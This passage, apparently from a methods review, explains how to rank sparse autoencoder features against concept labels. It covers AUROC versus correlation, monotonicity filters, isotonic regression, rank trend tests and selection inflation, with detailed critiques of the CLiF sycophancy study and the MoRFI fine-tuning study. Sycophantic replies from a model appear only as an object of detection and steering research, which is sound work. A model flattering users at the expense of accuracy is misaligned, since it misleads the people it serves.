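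The known-neurons column comes from neurons whose function is certain, such as the output units of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every neuron-concept pair in ten set-ups and measured how well the scores separated correct pairs from wrong ones. A perfect statistic would get 1, and guessing would get about 0. Correlation did best, with cosine similarity just behind at 0.87.

### From explaining one feature to ranking many

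These tests hold the neuron fixed and change the concept. A search for a feature does the opposite, which reverses each metric's bias. Suppose the concept is "pet" and the candidates are features that fire on dogs, on pets and on all animals. Precision cannot separate the dog feature from the pet feature, and recall cannot separate the animal feature from the pet feature. Oikarinen and colleagues find that AUROC scores narrow explanations too highly, so in a search it scores broad features too highly. This is consistent with the higher score it gives A, which has as many false alarms as hits.

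The size of the drop matters less in a search, where only the order of the features counts. On the same data, AUROC always ranks a perfect feature above one with false alarms, even if the gap is 0.00025. The difficulty is in ordering imperfect features, which are the usual case. If a concept appears in one text in 1,000, a feature that fires on every positive and an equal number of negatives scores 0.9995. A feature that has no false alarms but misses 1% of positives scores lower, at 0.995, although nearly everyone would consider it the better match.

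The known-neurons test is closer to a search, since it measures whether correct pairs rank highest. But it pools pairs from all neurons and concepts, so a statistic also does worse if its scores aren't comparable across them. Mean difference depends on each neuron's scale, and the AUPRC of an unrelated neuron depends on how rare the concept is. Rarity is constant in a search for one concept, so AUPRC may do better there than its low score of 0.69 suggests, but scale is still a problem for mean difference.

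Two statistics common in SAE work, Cohen's $d$ and MCC, are not among the 18. MCC is the correlation between two yes-or-no columns, so the correlation result on the simulated neurons, which either match a label or do not, applies to it directly. For a single concept, Cohen's $d$ ranks features in the same order as correlation. The experiments used neurons rather than SAE features, but the explanation for the failures is imbalance between positives and negatives, which depends only on how often a unit fires and how often a concept occurs. Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of random labels and got nearly the same results.

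Incomplete labels are the best reason to use AUROC despite its failure. Missing labels, such as the Nudix label absent from Swiss-Prot, lower precision, F1 and MCC but hardly change AUROC. Labels are often incomplete when a researcher generates positives by instructing a model and takes negatives from ordinary text, because some of that text will contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues consider it desirable in that situation for a statistic to be insensitive to missing labels, but advise against relying on such a statistic alone. A researcher can rank by AUROC and then have people read a sample of the false alarms to see whether the feature is too broad or the labels are incomplete.

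## Scoring features against graded labels

Sycophancy comes in degrees, but a reply that agrees a little too readily and one that praises the user lavishly get the same yes-or-no label. When examples have graded labels, researchers can look for features whose activation rises with the degree of the concept. Two methods from 2026 select features this way to try to exclude spurious ones, which should rarely rank several levels in the right order.

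### Two meanings of "monotone"

A monotone relationship never changes direction. For an SAE feature, this can mean either of two things:

- Mean activation rises with the degree of the concept, so the average activation at each level is at least as high as at the level below. This is a monotone feature. The term also covers features whose mean activation falls at every step.
- The probability of the concept rises with activation, so $P(\text{concept} \mid a)$ never falls as the activation $a$ increases.

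A feature can have one property without the other. In this invented example, half of 200 texts contain the concept:

| Activation | Texts with the concept | Texts without it | Share with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 80 | 30% |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The mean activation is higher on texts with the concept (0.85) than on texts without it (0.60), but most of the strongest activations are on texts without it. A feature can also fire only on texts with the concept but activate less strongly when the concept is stronger. For example, its activation might be 0 on neutral replies, 4 on mildly sycophantic ones and 3 on strongly sycophantic ones.

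Flagging replies above a threshold requires the probability of sycophancy to rise with activation, while measuring how sycophantic a reply is requires mean activation to rise with the degree of sycophancy.

### What weak and strong activations respond to

Anthropic found early evidence that a concept becomes more likely as a feature's activation rises. In a one-layer language model that its researchers studied in 2023, one feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. Arabic's share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5, so even the weakest firings were about 190 times as likely to be on Arabic as a random token was to be Arabic. Anthropic calls this share specificity, which is precision calculated separately for each range of activation.

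Checking for Arabic only requires looking at the characters. For more abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the feature's description, using about 1,000 activations per feature. The strongest activations all matched well, and weaker ones matched less closely. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. They chose the four features in this test for their simple descriptions, so other features may do worse.

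Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker match. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature may respond most to central examples and less to related ideas. The SAE may also separate features imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong. These possibilities matter for graded labels. For example, if activation represents confidence, a strong activation means that the reply is obviously sycophantic, but not necessarily very sycophantic.

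*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) later tested features across their whole range of activation. A person or a language model sees texts on which a feature fires, plus one on which it does not, and has to pick out this "intruder". Accuracy was up to 20% higher with texts from the top tenth of a feature's activations than with texts from the bottom tenth. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lower tenths, so weak activations are not just noise.

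In another version of the test, the feature also fired on the intruder, but at a different strength. Accuracy was close to chance when the two strengths were in neighbouring tenths, and higher when they were further apart. This suggests that readers can see what large differences in activation reflect in the text, but mostly not small ones. Carlson records only whether a concept is present, because it is unclear what the size of an activation means.

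### Measuring the rise with isotonic regression

Isotonic regression offers a way to measure how well a rising curve describes the relationship between activation and concept. It finds the non-decreasing function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - g(a_i)\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the yes-or-no label, coded as 1 or 0. The procedure is simple. Sort the examples by activation, calculate the share of positives at each value, and merge neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order until none remain. In the table above, the shares are 30%, 86% and 33%. The last two are in the wrong order, so they merge into a single group with a share of 76%.

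The fitted isotonic curve can never fall, so its shape is no evidence of a rising relationship. It is more useful to measure how much accuracy is lost by preventing the curve from falling. In the example, predicting 50% for every text gives a mean squared error of 0.250. Using the actual share at each activation lowers the error to 0.181, and the isotonic curve gives 0.198. The isotonic curve therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. With real data, researchers should fit the curves on some texts and measure the errors on others, since an isotonic curve usually rises even when the labels are random.

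### Rank correlations and the trend test

Rank statistics can measure whether activation rises with a graded label using only the order of the levels. Pearson correlation treats the levels as evenly spaced numbers, but nobody knows whether the step from neutral to mild sycophancy is as large as the step from mild to strong.

Spearman's $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between two sets of ranks. If there are no ties,

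$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an example's rank by activation and its rank by label. Kendall's $\tau$ compares pairs of examples instead. If $C$ pairs have the same order on both lists and $D$ pairs have opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ both run from −1 to 1. An SAE feature's many zeros are tied values. Software usually handles ties by giving them their average rank for $\rho$ and by adjusting the denominator for $\tau$. With a yes-or-no label, dividing $C-D$ (concordant minus discordant pairs) by the number of positive-negative pairs gives $2\,\text{AUROC}-1$, so Kendall's pair counting extends AUROC to labels with more than two levels.

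The Mann-Kendall test checks whether a sequence of values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has a trend. It adds up the signs of all the later-minus-earlier differences:

$$S = \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}(x_j - x_i)$$

If the values are independent and have no trend, $S$ has mean zero and variance $n(n-1)(2n+5)/18$, which gives a p-value. Without ties, $S$ equals $C-D$, so this is a significance test for Kendall's $\tau$.

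A feature can correlate strongly with the graded labels without being monotone. Suppose its mean activations at seven levels are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5 and 0.9. Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.89 (p = 0.007), and Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.81, with a Mann-Kendall p-value of 0.016. Both tests show a clear upward trend, but the mean falls at the last step. The means can also rise at every step while activations vary so much within each level that they barely predict the level of a single reply.

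### CLiF: features that rise with sycophancy

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, created graded examples by having a model rewrite its own replies. Their method, CLiF, has four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes a balanced reply to a user who describes their background and then asks a multiple-choice question. This reply is level 0.
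2. The model rewrites the reply to be more sycophantic, then rewrites the result twice more, giving levels +1, +2 and +3. Starting again from level 0, it writes three increasingly dismissive versions, levels −1, −2 and −3.
3. An SAE with 65,536 features converts the replies into activations, and the researchers average each feature over all the replies at each level.
4. They keep features whose means, $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ at level $\ell$, are in order on either side of level 0:

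$$\bar a^{(0)} \le \bar a^{(+1)} \le \bar a^{(+2)} \le \bar a^{(+3)} \quad\text{or}\quad \bar a^{(0)} \le \bar a^{(-1)} \le \bar a^{(-2)} \le \bar a^{(-3)}$$

The main dataset has 25 prompts, each with a reply at all seven levels of sycophancy, for a total of 175 replies. The topic and the user stay the same as sycophancy increases, so a cooking feature is unlikely to rise with the level. This is an advantage over collecting sycophantic and ordinary replies from different sources.

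The levels count rewrites, however, and do not directly measure sycophancy. Bohacek and colleagues had language models rate the replies, with these averages:

| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (−10 to 10) | −9.22 | −8.52 | −5.78 | 6.04 | 9.70 | 9.88 | 9.50 |
| Overt flattery (0 to 4) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Belief conformity (0 to 4) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
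| Politeness (0 to 4) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 2.48 | 1.60 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Length in tokens | 351 | 396 | 412 | 454 | 431 | 394 | 370 |

The sycophancy ratings correlate strongly with the level ($\rho$ = 0.89 over individual replies), but nearly all of the increase comes before level +1. The "neutral" replies are already quite sycophantic, and the three sycophantic levels get almost the same rating, with a slight drop at the highest level. A feature whose mean activation followed these ratings exactly would fail the filter.

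### How many features pass by luck

For a null feature, the four means from level 0 to level +3 differ only by noise. If the noise at each level is independent, all 24 orders are equally likely, so a null feature has a 1 in 24 chance of passing the sycophancy filter. In a dictionary of 65,536 null features, about 2,700 would pass this filter, and about 5,200 would pass either this filter or the one for dismissive replies.

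The noise is probably not independent, because each reply is a rewrite of the one before. If one version happens to contain a long list, the next probably will too. In the extreme case, every rewrite keeps all earlier changes and adds a random one. Each of the three steps is then equally likely to raise or lower the mean, so a null feature passes 1 time in 8. That would be about 8,200 features for the sycophancy filter alone. The real rate for null features is likely to be between 1 in 8 and the rate for independent noise.

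Adding prompts reduces the noise in each mean, but a null feature is just as likely to pass because the filter ignores the size of the steps. A stricter filter that requires all seven levels to rise in order would pass about 13 null features if the noise is independent, and about 1,000 if it accumulates. Researchers could also repeat the filter on fresh prompts. With independent noise, about 114 null features would pass the sycophancy filter both times.

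Another problem is that the filter allows ties, so features that fire rarely or never can pass. A feature that never fires passes with a mean of zero at all four levels. A feature that fires on only one of the 100 replies from level 0 to level +3 passes if that reply is at level +3, which has a 1 in 4 chance. Requiring a strict increase at each step would remove both kinds. Features that never fire cannot affect a classifier, but they inflate the number of selected features.

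Ordered means are also common in these data for reasons other than luck. Bohacek and colleagues found that 30% to 36% of the raw dimensions of the activity vector in 11 layers had monotone means across the levels, and they conclude that the signal is spread across layers. With seven levels, independent noise would produce ordered means in only 0.04% of dimensions, and accumulating noise in about 3%. But if a third of arbitrary dimensions change steadily, rewriting must alter the text in many ways at once, so a steady change is only weak evidence that a feature responds to sycophancy in particular.

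### What rises along with the level

Bohacek and colleagues suggest that a feature that scales with a behaviour is more likely to cause it than merely correlate with it. Correlates can scale with the level too, so the researchers checked several aspects of style. From level −3 to level +3, the share of polite words tripled, positive sentiment roughly doubled and hedging almost disappeared. They describe these shifts as modest compared with the change in sycophancy ratings.

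They also point out that length peaks at level 0 rather than rising steadily. A feature that is more active in shorter replies could still pass both filters, because the filter looks at each side of level 0 separately and the replies get shorter at every step away from level 0 in both directions.

Another check compared the selected features with random sets of unselected ones. For each set, Bohacek and colleagues measured how strongly its combined activation correlated with ratings of seven attributes:

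| Attribute | Selected features | Random sets (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Submissive language | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Failure to correct false assumptions | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Belief conformity | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The comparison favours the selected features, because every feature in the random sets had failed the filter. Even so, the selected features show no link to the last two attributes, which are the closest to Bohacek and colleagues' definition of sycophancy as tailoring answers to the user's preferences at the expense of accuracy. The link is missing because the model was instructed to keep the core information and change the tone when rewriting, so the replies became more flattering without agreeing more with the user.

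The selected features fit this explanation. One had the automatic description "God's omnipresence and timeless nature", and another was about throat care with liquids or lozenges. Bohacek and colleagues rewrote such descriptions using their own replies, and changed the throat-care description to praise that calls the user's words sweet or like nectar. The original descriptions may have been more accurate. The most sycophantic replies call users omnipotent and their words honeyed, so features for religious or sweet-tasting things would fire on them. Checking whether the features also fire on hymns and cough-medicine leaflets would help settle this.

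### Detection and steering with CLiF features

To test detection, Bohacek and colleagues trained two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), to tell levels −3, 0 and +3 apart. They tested both on the original kind of prompt and on three new topics. The table shows accuracy with all SAE features and with only the selected ones.

| Classifier | Features | Original | Non-US policy | Office | Culture |
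|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Logistic regression | Selected | 96.7% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| SVM | All | 90.0% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| SVM | Selected | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Selection helps the SVM on every test set but makes logistic regression worse on two of the four. Each new topic has 20 scenarios and 60 replies, so one error changes accuracy by 1.7 points. The task is also easy, since logistic regression on the raw activity vectors, without an SAE, reached 94.5% to 97.3% depending on the layer.

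Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 60% to 64% on the original prompts when asked to classify the replies directly. The labels partly explain the low score. Level-0 replies were labelled "neutral" but had an average sycophancy rating of 6.04, so calling them sycophantic was reasonable but counted as an error.

The steering experiment tested ways to make the model less sycophantic in 50 scenarios. The feature interventions either set selected features to zero or pushed their activations in the opposite direction. A language model checked each reply for three signs of sycophancy, and the score was the share it found, so lower is better. The best of ten CLiF configurations scored 0.33, the same as the best system prompt. Persona vectors, which steer along a direction in the raw activity, scored 0.43, and SAE features chosen without the ordering filter scored 0.45 and 0.47.

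However, the ten CLiF configurations ranged from 0.33 to 0.48. The other four that set features to zero scored between 0.42 and 0.48, no better overall than persona vectors. The features evidently have some influence on sycophancy, but choosing the best of ten results on the same 50 scenarios probably exaggerates the ordering filter's advantage.

### MoRFI: features that change with the training data

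*MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) applies the idea to models instead of texts. It investigates why a language model recalls fewer facts after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) when that dataset contains facts the model did not already know. The graded label is the percentage of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each model, they sorted questions about people, places and works into known and unknown by checking whether the model could answer them. They then made seven training sets of equal size, in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the facts were unknown. They trained each model on each set for six lengths of time, which gave 42 fine-tuned versions per model.

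To select features, they ran about 10,000 development questions through all 42 versions and recorded SAE activations in the middle layer. The selection then works as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of questions from the originals, with replacement. This is a bootstrap sample, in which some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average each feature's activation over the sampled questions and the six training lengths. This leaves seven means, one for each percentage.
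3. Keep the feature if Spearman's test and the Mann-Kendall test both find a trend in the same direction with p below 0.05.
4. Rank the remaining features by how much their mean changes between 0% and 100% unknown facts, and keep the top 1,000 in each direction.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 bootstrap samples, and select only the features that make the top 1,000 every time.

This left between 160 and 713 candidates per direction, or 0.5% to 2.2% of the dictionary. Candidates need not be strictly monotone, because seven means can pass both tests with up to three pairs in the wrong order. The feature in the earlier example, whose mean fell at the last step, would therefore pass. Requiring Spearman's test as well adds nothing here, because any seven untied means that pass the Mann-Kendall test at this level also pass Spearman's.

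### Does the bootstrap replace a correction?

With tens of thousands of features and a 5% threshold, researchers would normally correct for the number of tests. Dimakopoulos and colleagues do not, because a feature has to pass both tests, stay among the top 1,000 in every bootstrap sample and then prove useful in steering. They argue that a feature that passes by chance in one sample will not meet all these requirements.

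That is true if the luck comes from the choice of questions. But the fine-tuned models also differ by chance, for example in which facts were in each training set. The bootstrap resamples the questions but keeps the same 42 models, so if a feature's seven means are in order because of random differences between the models, they can stay in order in every sample. Resampling changes the means very little because there are about 10,000 questions and all the models share the same sample.

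If the percentage of unknown facts has no effect on a feature and the feature's seven means are independent, all 5,040 orders of the means are equally likely. Of these, 76 (1.5%) pass both tests as an upward trend and another 76 (1.5%) as a downward trend.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Expected to pass the tests by luck, per direction | Selected, one number per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
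| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 494 | 160 and 261 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32,768 | 494 | 713 and 463 |
| Mistral 7B | 65,536 | 988 | 642 and 611 |

The expected numbers are upper estimates, because many features never fire on short factual questions and some chance trends are too small to pass the bootstrap or reach the top 1,000. Still, there are too few candidates to conclude from their number alone that most of them respond to unknown facts.

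Averaging over six training lengths does not change the 1.5%, but it helps by making random differences between the models smaller. Trends that arise by chance are then more likely to fail the bootstrap or to rank below real ones by size. If all six lengths used the same training set, differences due to which facts it contained may remain. A check that requires no further training would be to shuffle the seven percentages among the training sets, run the selection again and count the candidates.

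### Steering with MoRFI features

The steering tests are stronger evidence than the bootstrap. Dimakopoulos and colleagues took the version of each model trained longest on unknown facts alone, and added or subtracted one candidate feature's direction at a time. They kept up to 40 features that improved accuracy on the development questions, tried 15 strengths for each, and reported the ten best.

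The best single feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, a relative increase of 33.4%. The version trained only on known facts scored 33.3%, so the feature recovered more than a third of the difference. For the best features in all three models, this version also got 72% to 87% of the newly correct answers right. This suggests that fine-tuning had made these facts harder to reach without erasing them.

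Choosing features and strengths on the development questions could have inflated the gains, so Dimakopoulos and colleagues also evaluated the 12 best features on separate test questions. The average relative gain was 21.2%, down from 23.0% on the development questions. The gain rose slightly for Llama, from 20.7% to 21.9%, but fell from 14.5% to 10.4% for Gemma and from 33.8% to 31.3% for Mistral. The gains are therefore mostly real, at least for these fine-tuned models.

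The steering results are weaker evidence on whether the trends themselves matter. For both Llama and Mistral, the best result came from subtracting a feature that had already declined as the share of unknown facts rose. If unknown facts did harm by weakening that feature, strengthening it should have helped instead. The interventions were also two to four times as large as the whole shift in average activity between the models trained on known and unknown facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues accept that steering does not show that these directions are the mechanism of forgetting.

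The controls were ten features that had no significant trend and changed the least across the training sets. Steering with them mostly lowered accuracy, and any improvements were much smaller than with the best candidates. A feature that never fires on the questions would qualify as a control because its change is zero, so the controls may differ from the candidates in how active they are as well as in trend.

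A simpler method, ranking features by the difference in mean activation between the 0% and 100% models, gave a list that shared only 18% to 41% of its features with MoRFI's. Dimakopoulos and colleagues then steered with the highest-ranked features that MoRFI had rejected. They tested 40 features for each combination of model, trend and steering direction, at one fixed strength. Steering improved accuracy in only 11% of these tests for Llama, 24% for Gemma and 33% for Mistral.

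MoRFI's best feature beat the best rejected feature in 11 of the 12 combinations. The comparison was uneven, because MoRFI's best feature was chosen from hundreds of candidates and the best rejected feature from only 40. A fairer comparison would use the share of all MoRFI candidates that improve accuracy. However, five of MoRFI's 12 best features were missing from the simpler list, so the trend tests do find useful features that a comparison of the two extremes misses.

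### What an ordering filter removes and what it lets through

An ordering filter removes most null features, and features that rise and then clearly fall. It also removes some good features. Suppose a feature detects sycophancy perfectly but responds equally to mild and strong cases. Its true mean is the same at levels +1, +2 and +3, so its measured means fall in random order, and the feature passes only 1 time in 6. An ordering filter is therefore a poor way to find features that signal whether a concept is present. A trend test is less strict, because it allows a few pairs to be in the wrong order.

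Features that track anything else that rises with the label also pass, including flattery and exuberant vocabulary in CLiF. In MoRFI, the facts a model does not know are probably about more obscure people and places, so obscurity increases with the percentage of unknown facts. A feature that responds to training on obscure names would pass every trend test. Adding levels or bootstrap samples cannot separate the effect of obscurity from the effect of unknown facts. Researchers would need training sets in which known and unknown facts are equally obscure.

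## How choosing the best of many features inflates its score

At the end of a search, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring feature or features. Each score is partly noise because it comes from a limited number of examples, and the highest of many scores is usually one that noise has raised. A feature unrelated to the concept can therefore score high. A feature that does respond to the concept also tends to score higher on the data used to choose it than on fresh data, a difference called selection inflation.

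### How high the best null feature scores

Suppose a researcher correlates $m$ features with a label on $n$ examples, and all of them are null features. The correlation $r$ of any one feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that it lies further than $x$ from zero is at most about $2e^{-nx^2/2}$, so the expected number of features beyond $x$ is at most about $2m\,e^{-nx^2/2}$. The best feature should lie roughly where this number falls to one:

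$$2m\,e^{-nx^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |r|_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m)}{n}}$$

For 16,384 features and 100 examples, this gives 0.46. This estimate is slightly too high because the bound on the chance is loose. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) prove in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* that $n|r|_{\max}^2$ behaves like the largest of $m$ squared draws from a standard normal distribution. For large $m$, that maximum is close to $2\ln m - \ln\ln m$, which lowers the estimate to 0.41.

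With only 100 examples, the normal approximation is slightly inaccurate. According to *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017), when both columns are normally distributed, $r^2$ for one null feature exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$. Under this distribution, the best of 16,384 null features typically reaches a correlation of 0.40 with 100 examples and 0.13 with 1,000. The table gives the median of the largest absolute correlation.

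| Null features | 50 examples | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 131,072 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 34 million | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.40 would look like a real result. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, it corresponds to a Cohen's $d$ of 0.87, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large effects.

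The highest correlation that arises by chance depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of features, which affects it only through its logarithm. Going from 16,384 features to 34 million, the size of the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained, raises this correlation less than halving the examples from 100 to 50 does. Using a small dictionary therefore does little to prevent inflated scores when there are few labelled examples.

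Chance inflates a score more when features are combined. Fan and colleagues use the example of a gene-expression dataset with 90 people and 47,292 measurements per person. A standard selection method picked 25 of these measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the fit had a correlation of 0.92. In a dataset of that size, the best single null measurement would typically reach about 0.44. But the 0.92 should be compared with the best fit that any 25 null measurements could achieve together, which is much higher than 0.44.

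### Where the formula goes wrong for SAE features

The table assumes independent features, independent examples and roughly normal values. SAE activations violate all three assumptions, which makes some of the table's figures too high and others too low.

Overlap between features slightly lowers the highest score expected by chance, because two features that fire on the same texts count as little more than one attempt. If overlap reduced 16,384 features to the equivalent of 8,192, the typical highest score with 100 examples would fall from 0.40 to 0.38. In simulations with 1,000 variables, Fan and colleagues found that giving half of them a correlation of 0.8 with one another had little effect on the largest chance correlations. Features that never fire also reduce the number of attempts. If three quarters of the 16,384 never fire on the 100 texts, the typical highest score is 0.37.

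Sparsity can raise or lower the score, depending on how common the concept is. Suppose every feature fires on three of 100 texts, always at the same strength. If 50 texts contain the concept, a feature that fires only on texts containing it has a correlation of just 0.18, so the table's 0.40 is far too high. If only five texts contain the concept, a feature that fires on three of them has a correlation of 0.77. A null feature does this one time in 16,170, so a dictionary of 16,384 such features would contain about one, and the table's figure is far too low. Fan and colleagues warn that the theory for the largest correlation is sensitive to heavy tails, and a column of zeros with a few large values has heavy tails.

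When examples depend on each other, the best score expected by chance is higher, because $n$, the effective number of independent examples, is smaller than the number of rows. This is the most serious of the errors when each row is a token.

### How correlated tokens lower $n$

The earlier correction for tokens that share a text used a single correlation, $\rho$. When a researcher correlates a feature with a label, $\rho$ becomes the product of two within-text correlations, $\rho_a$ for the activations and $\rho_y$ for the labels. With $g$ tokens per text, the effective number of examples is about

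$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(g-1)\,\rho_a\,\rho_y}$$

For the earlier example of fifty replies of 200 tokens each, a search through 16,384 null features gives:

| Within-text correlation of activations | Within-text correlation of labels | Effective examples | Best chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 (labels vary within a reply) | 3,344 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 1 (one label per reply) | 913 | 0.14 |
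| 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.55 |

With one label per reply and a within-text correlation of only 0.05, chance alone typically produces a score of 0.14. A researcher who treats the tokens as independent would consider anything well above 0.04 real, including that score. Features that stay on for most of a reply are the most likely to rank first by chance, because they have the fewest effective examples.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may have had it, but included too little detail about their methods to tell.

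### Selection inflation among real features

Features that do respond to the concept are subject to luck as well. Suppose several features are equally good, each with a true correlation of 0.30 with the label. With 100 examples, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so some of the features will score 0.20 and others 0.40. The researcher picks the highest. If the errors are independent, the winner's average score is as follows:

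| Equally good features | Winner's score, 100 examples | Winner's score, 1,000 examples | Score on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

With 20 features and 100 examples, the top-ranked feature loses more than a third of its score on fresh data. It was no better than the other 19, and ranked first because of sampling error that does not recur in the new data.

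Inflation can also put the wrong feature first. Suppose one feature has a true correlation of 0.40 with the concept, and 100 others have 0.25. With 100 examples, the highest-scoring of the weaker features reaches 0.49 on average, so the best feature comes first in fewer than one search in five. Features of similar quality are common in large dictionaries, where a concept may have several variants.

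When one feature scores far above the rest, it would rank first on almost any sample, and its score hardly falls on new data. The beta-barrel feature in Simon and Zou's study, with an F1 of 0.998, is an example. The inflation depends on how close the other features' scores are to the top score, so the top score alone is not enough to judge it. A list of the top 20 scores is more informative, because if the best feature is barely ahead of the others, chance has probably raised its score.

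### Rare features with perfect records

Features that fire rarely are especially likely to score well by chance when the ranking statistic rewards precision. Suppose half of the texts contain the concept, and a feature unrelated to the concept fires on five texts at random. The chance that all five contain the concept is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. Among 1,000 such features, about 31 will have perfect precision.

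| Texts on which the feature fires | Chance of perfect precision | Expected number among 1,000 null features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 125 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

A feature that has a true precision of 0.95 and fires on 200 texts will almost certainly make at least one mistake, so all 31 lucky features rank above it.

A perfect record on five texts is weak evidence even for a single feature chosen in advance, because the 95% lower confidence limit on its precision is only 0.55. For 40 hits out of 40, the limit is 0.93. In the earlier example, feature C has the first record and feature B has the second, so B is much better supported.

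Ratios have a similar weakness. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies SAEs trained on small language models from the Pythia family. It pairs each feature with the most enriched next token, where enrichment is the token's share of next tokens where the feature fires divided by its share of the whole text. This ratio cannot exceed 10 for a token that makes up a tenth of the text, but it can reach 100,000 for a token that occurs once in 100,000. Ranking by enrichment therefore favours rare tokens.

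The study took the 150 most enriched features from each of four model layers and tested them on a separate fifth of the data. Of the 600 features, 191 (nearly a third) could not be tested because their paired token occurred too rarely in that fifth, though their pairings may still be correct.

When positives are plentiful, F1 and correlation give low scores to features that rarely fire, because a feature that fires on five of 500 positives has a recall of only 1%. With only five or ten positives, a few chance firings are enough for high recall as well as high precision, so F1 and correlation no longer screen out these features.

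### Searches that nobody counts

The number of features in the dictionary is only part of $m$. Researchers also choose among layers, dictionary sizes, pooling rules, firing thresholds, ranking statistics and wordings of the concept. If they try several options and keep the one with the best result, every option they tried increases $m$.

Suppose a researcher looking for sycophancy tries 12 layers, three dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer, three pooling rules, five thresholds and four definitions of sycophancy. That is 2,160 versions of the search and about 35 million candidates. If the candidates were all independent, the highest correlation expected by chance with 100 examples would be 0.53, compared with 0.40 for a single version. The true figure lies between the two because neighbouring layers and similar thresholds give similar results. Readers cannot tell where it lies if a paper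 reports only the final version.

Some researchers describe their searches in enough detail to count the options. *ProtSAE* (2025), which trains SAEs on protein models with guidance from known biological concepts, tries eight thresholds for each concept and keeps the one with the highest F1. Simon and Zou tried five thresholds, but they also trained 20 SAEs for each of the six layers and kept one per layer. That makes about 6.1 million combinations of layer, SAE, feature and threshold for a single protein concept. Choosing among SAEs did little to inflate any one concept's score, because they chose each SAE by averaging the best F1 scores for 135 concepts. None of these choices used the test proteins.

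Trying several ranking statistics is a search too. Oikarinen and colleagues list four choices behind any score: the statistic, the source of the labels, the size of the unit (such as a token or a whole text) and the dataset. With 18 statistics available, a researcher who dislikes the top feature under one can easily find another where a more plausible feature ranks first. Each statistic may be defensible, so the researcher may not think of this as searching.

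Researchers often do the last search by eye. For example, a researcher reads the top texts for the 20 highest-ranked features, picks the feature that looks most like sycophancy and puts its three most convincing texts in a figure. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, distinguish selectively reporting accurate results from distorting the results themselves. This is selective reporting because the feature may fire on all three texts, but they don't show what else it fires on.

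People also lose track of their own searches. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests, until they no longer know which came first. The same can happen when researchers browse SAE features interactively. A researcher who looks at features for an afternoon before writing down a hypothesis has already done much of the selection.

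Held-out data can also become part of the search. If a feature does badly on the held-out texts and the researcher goes back to try another layer, those texts have influenced which feature is chosen next.

### The precedent in brain imaging

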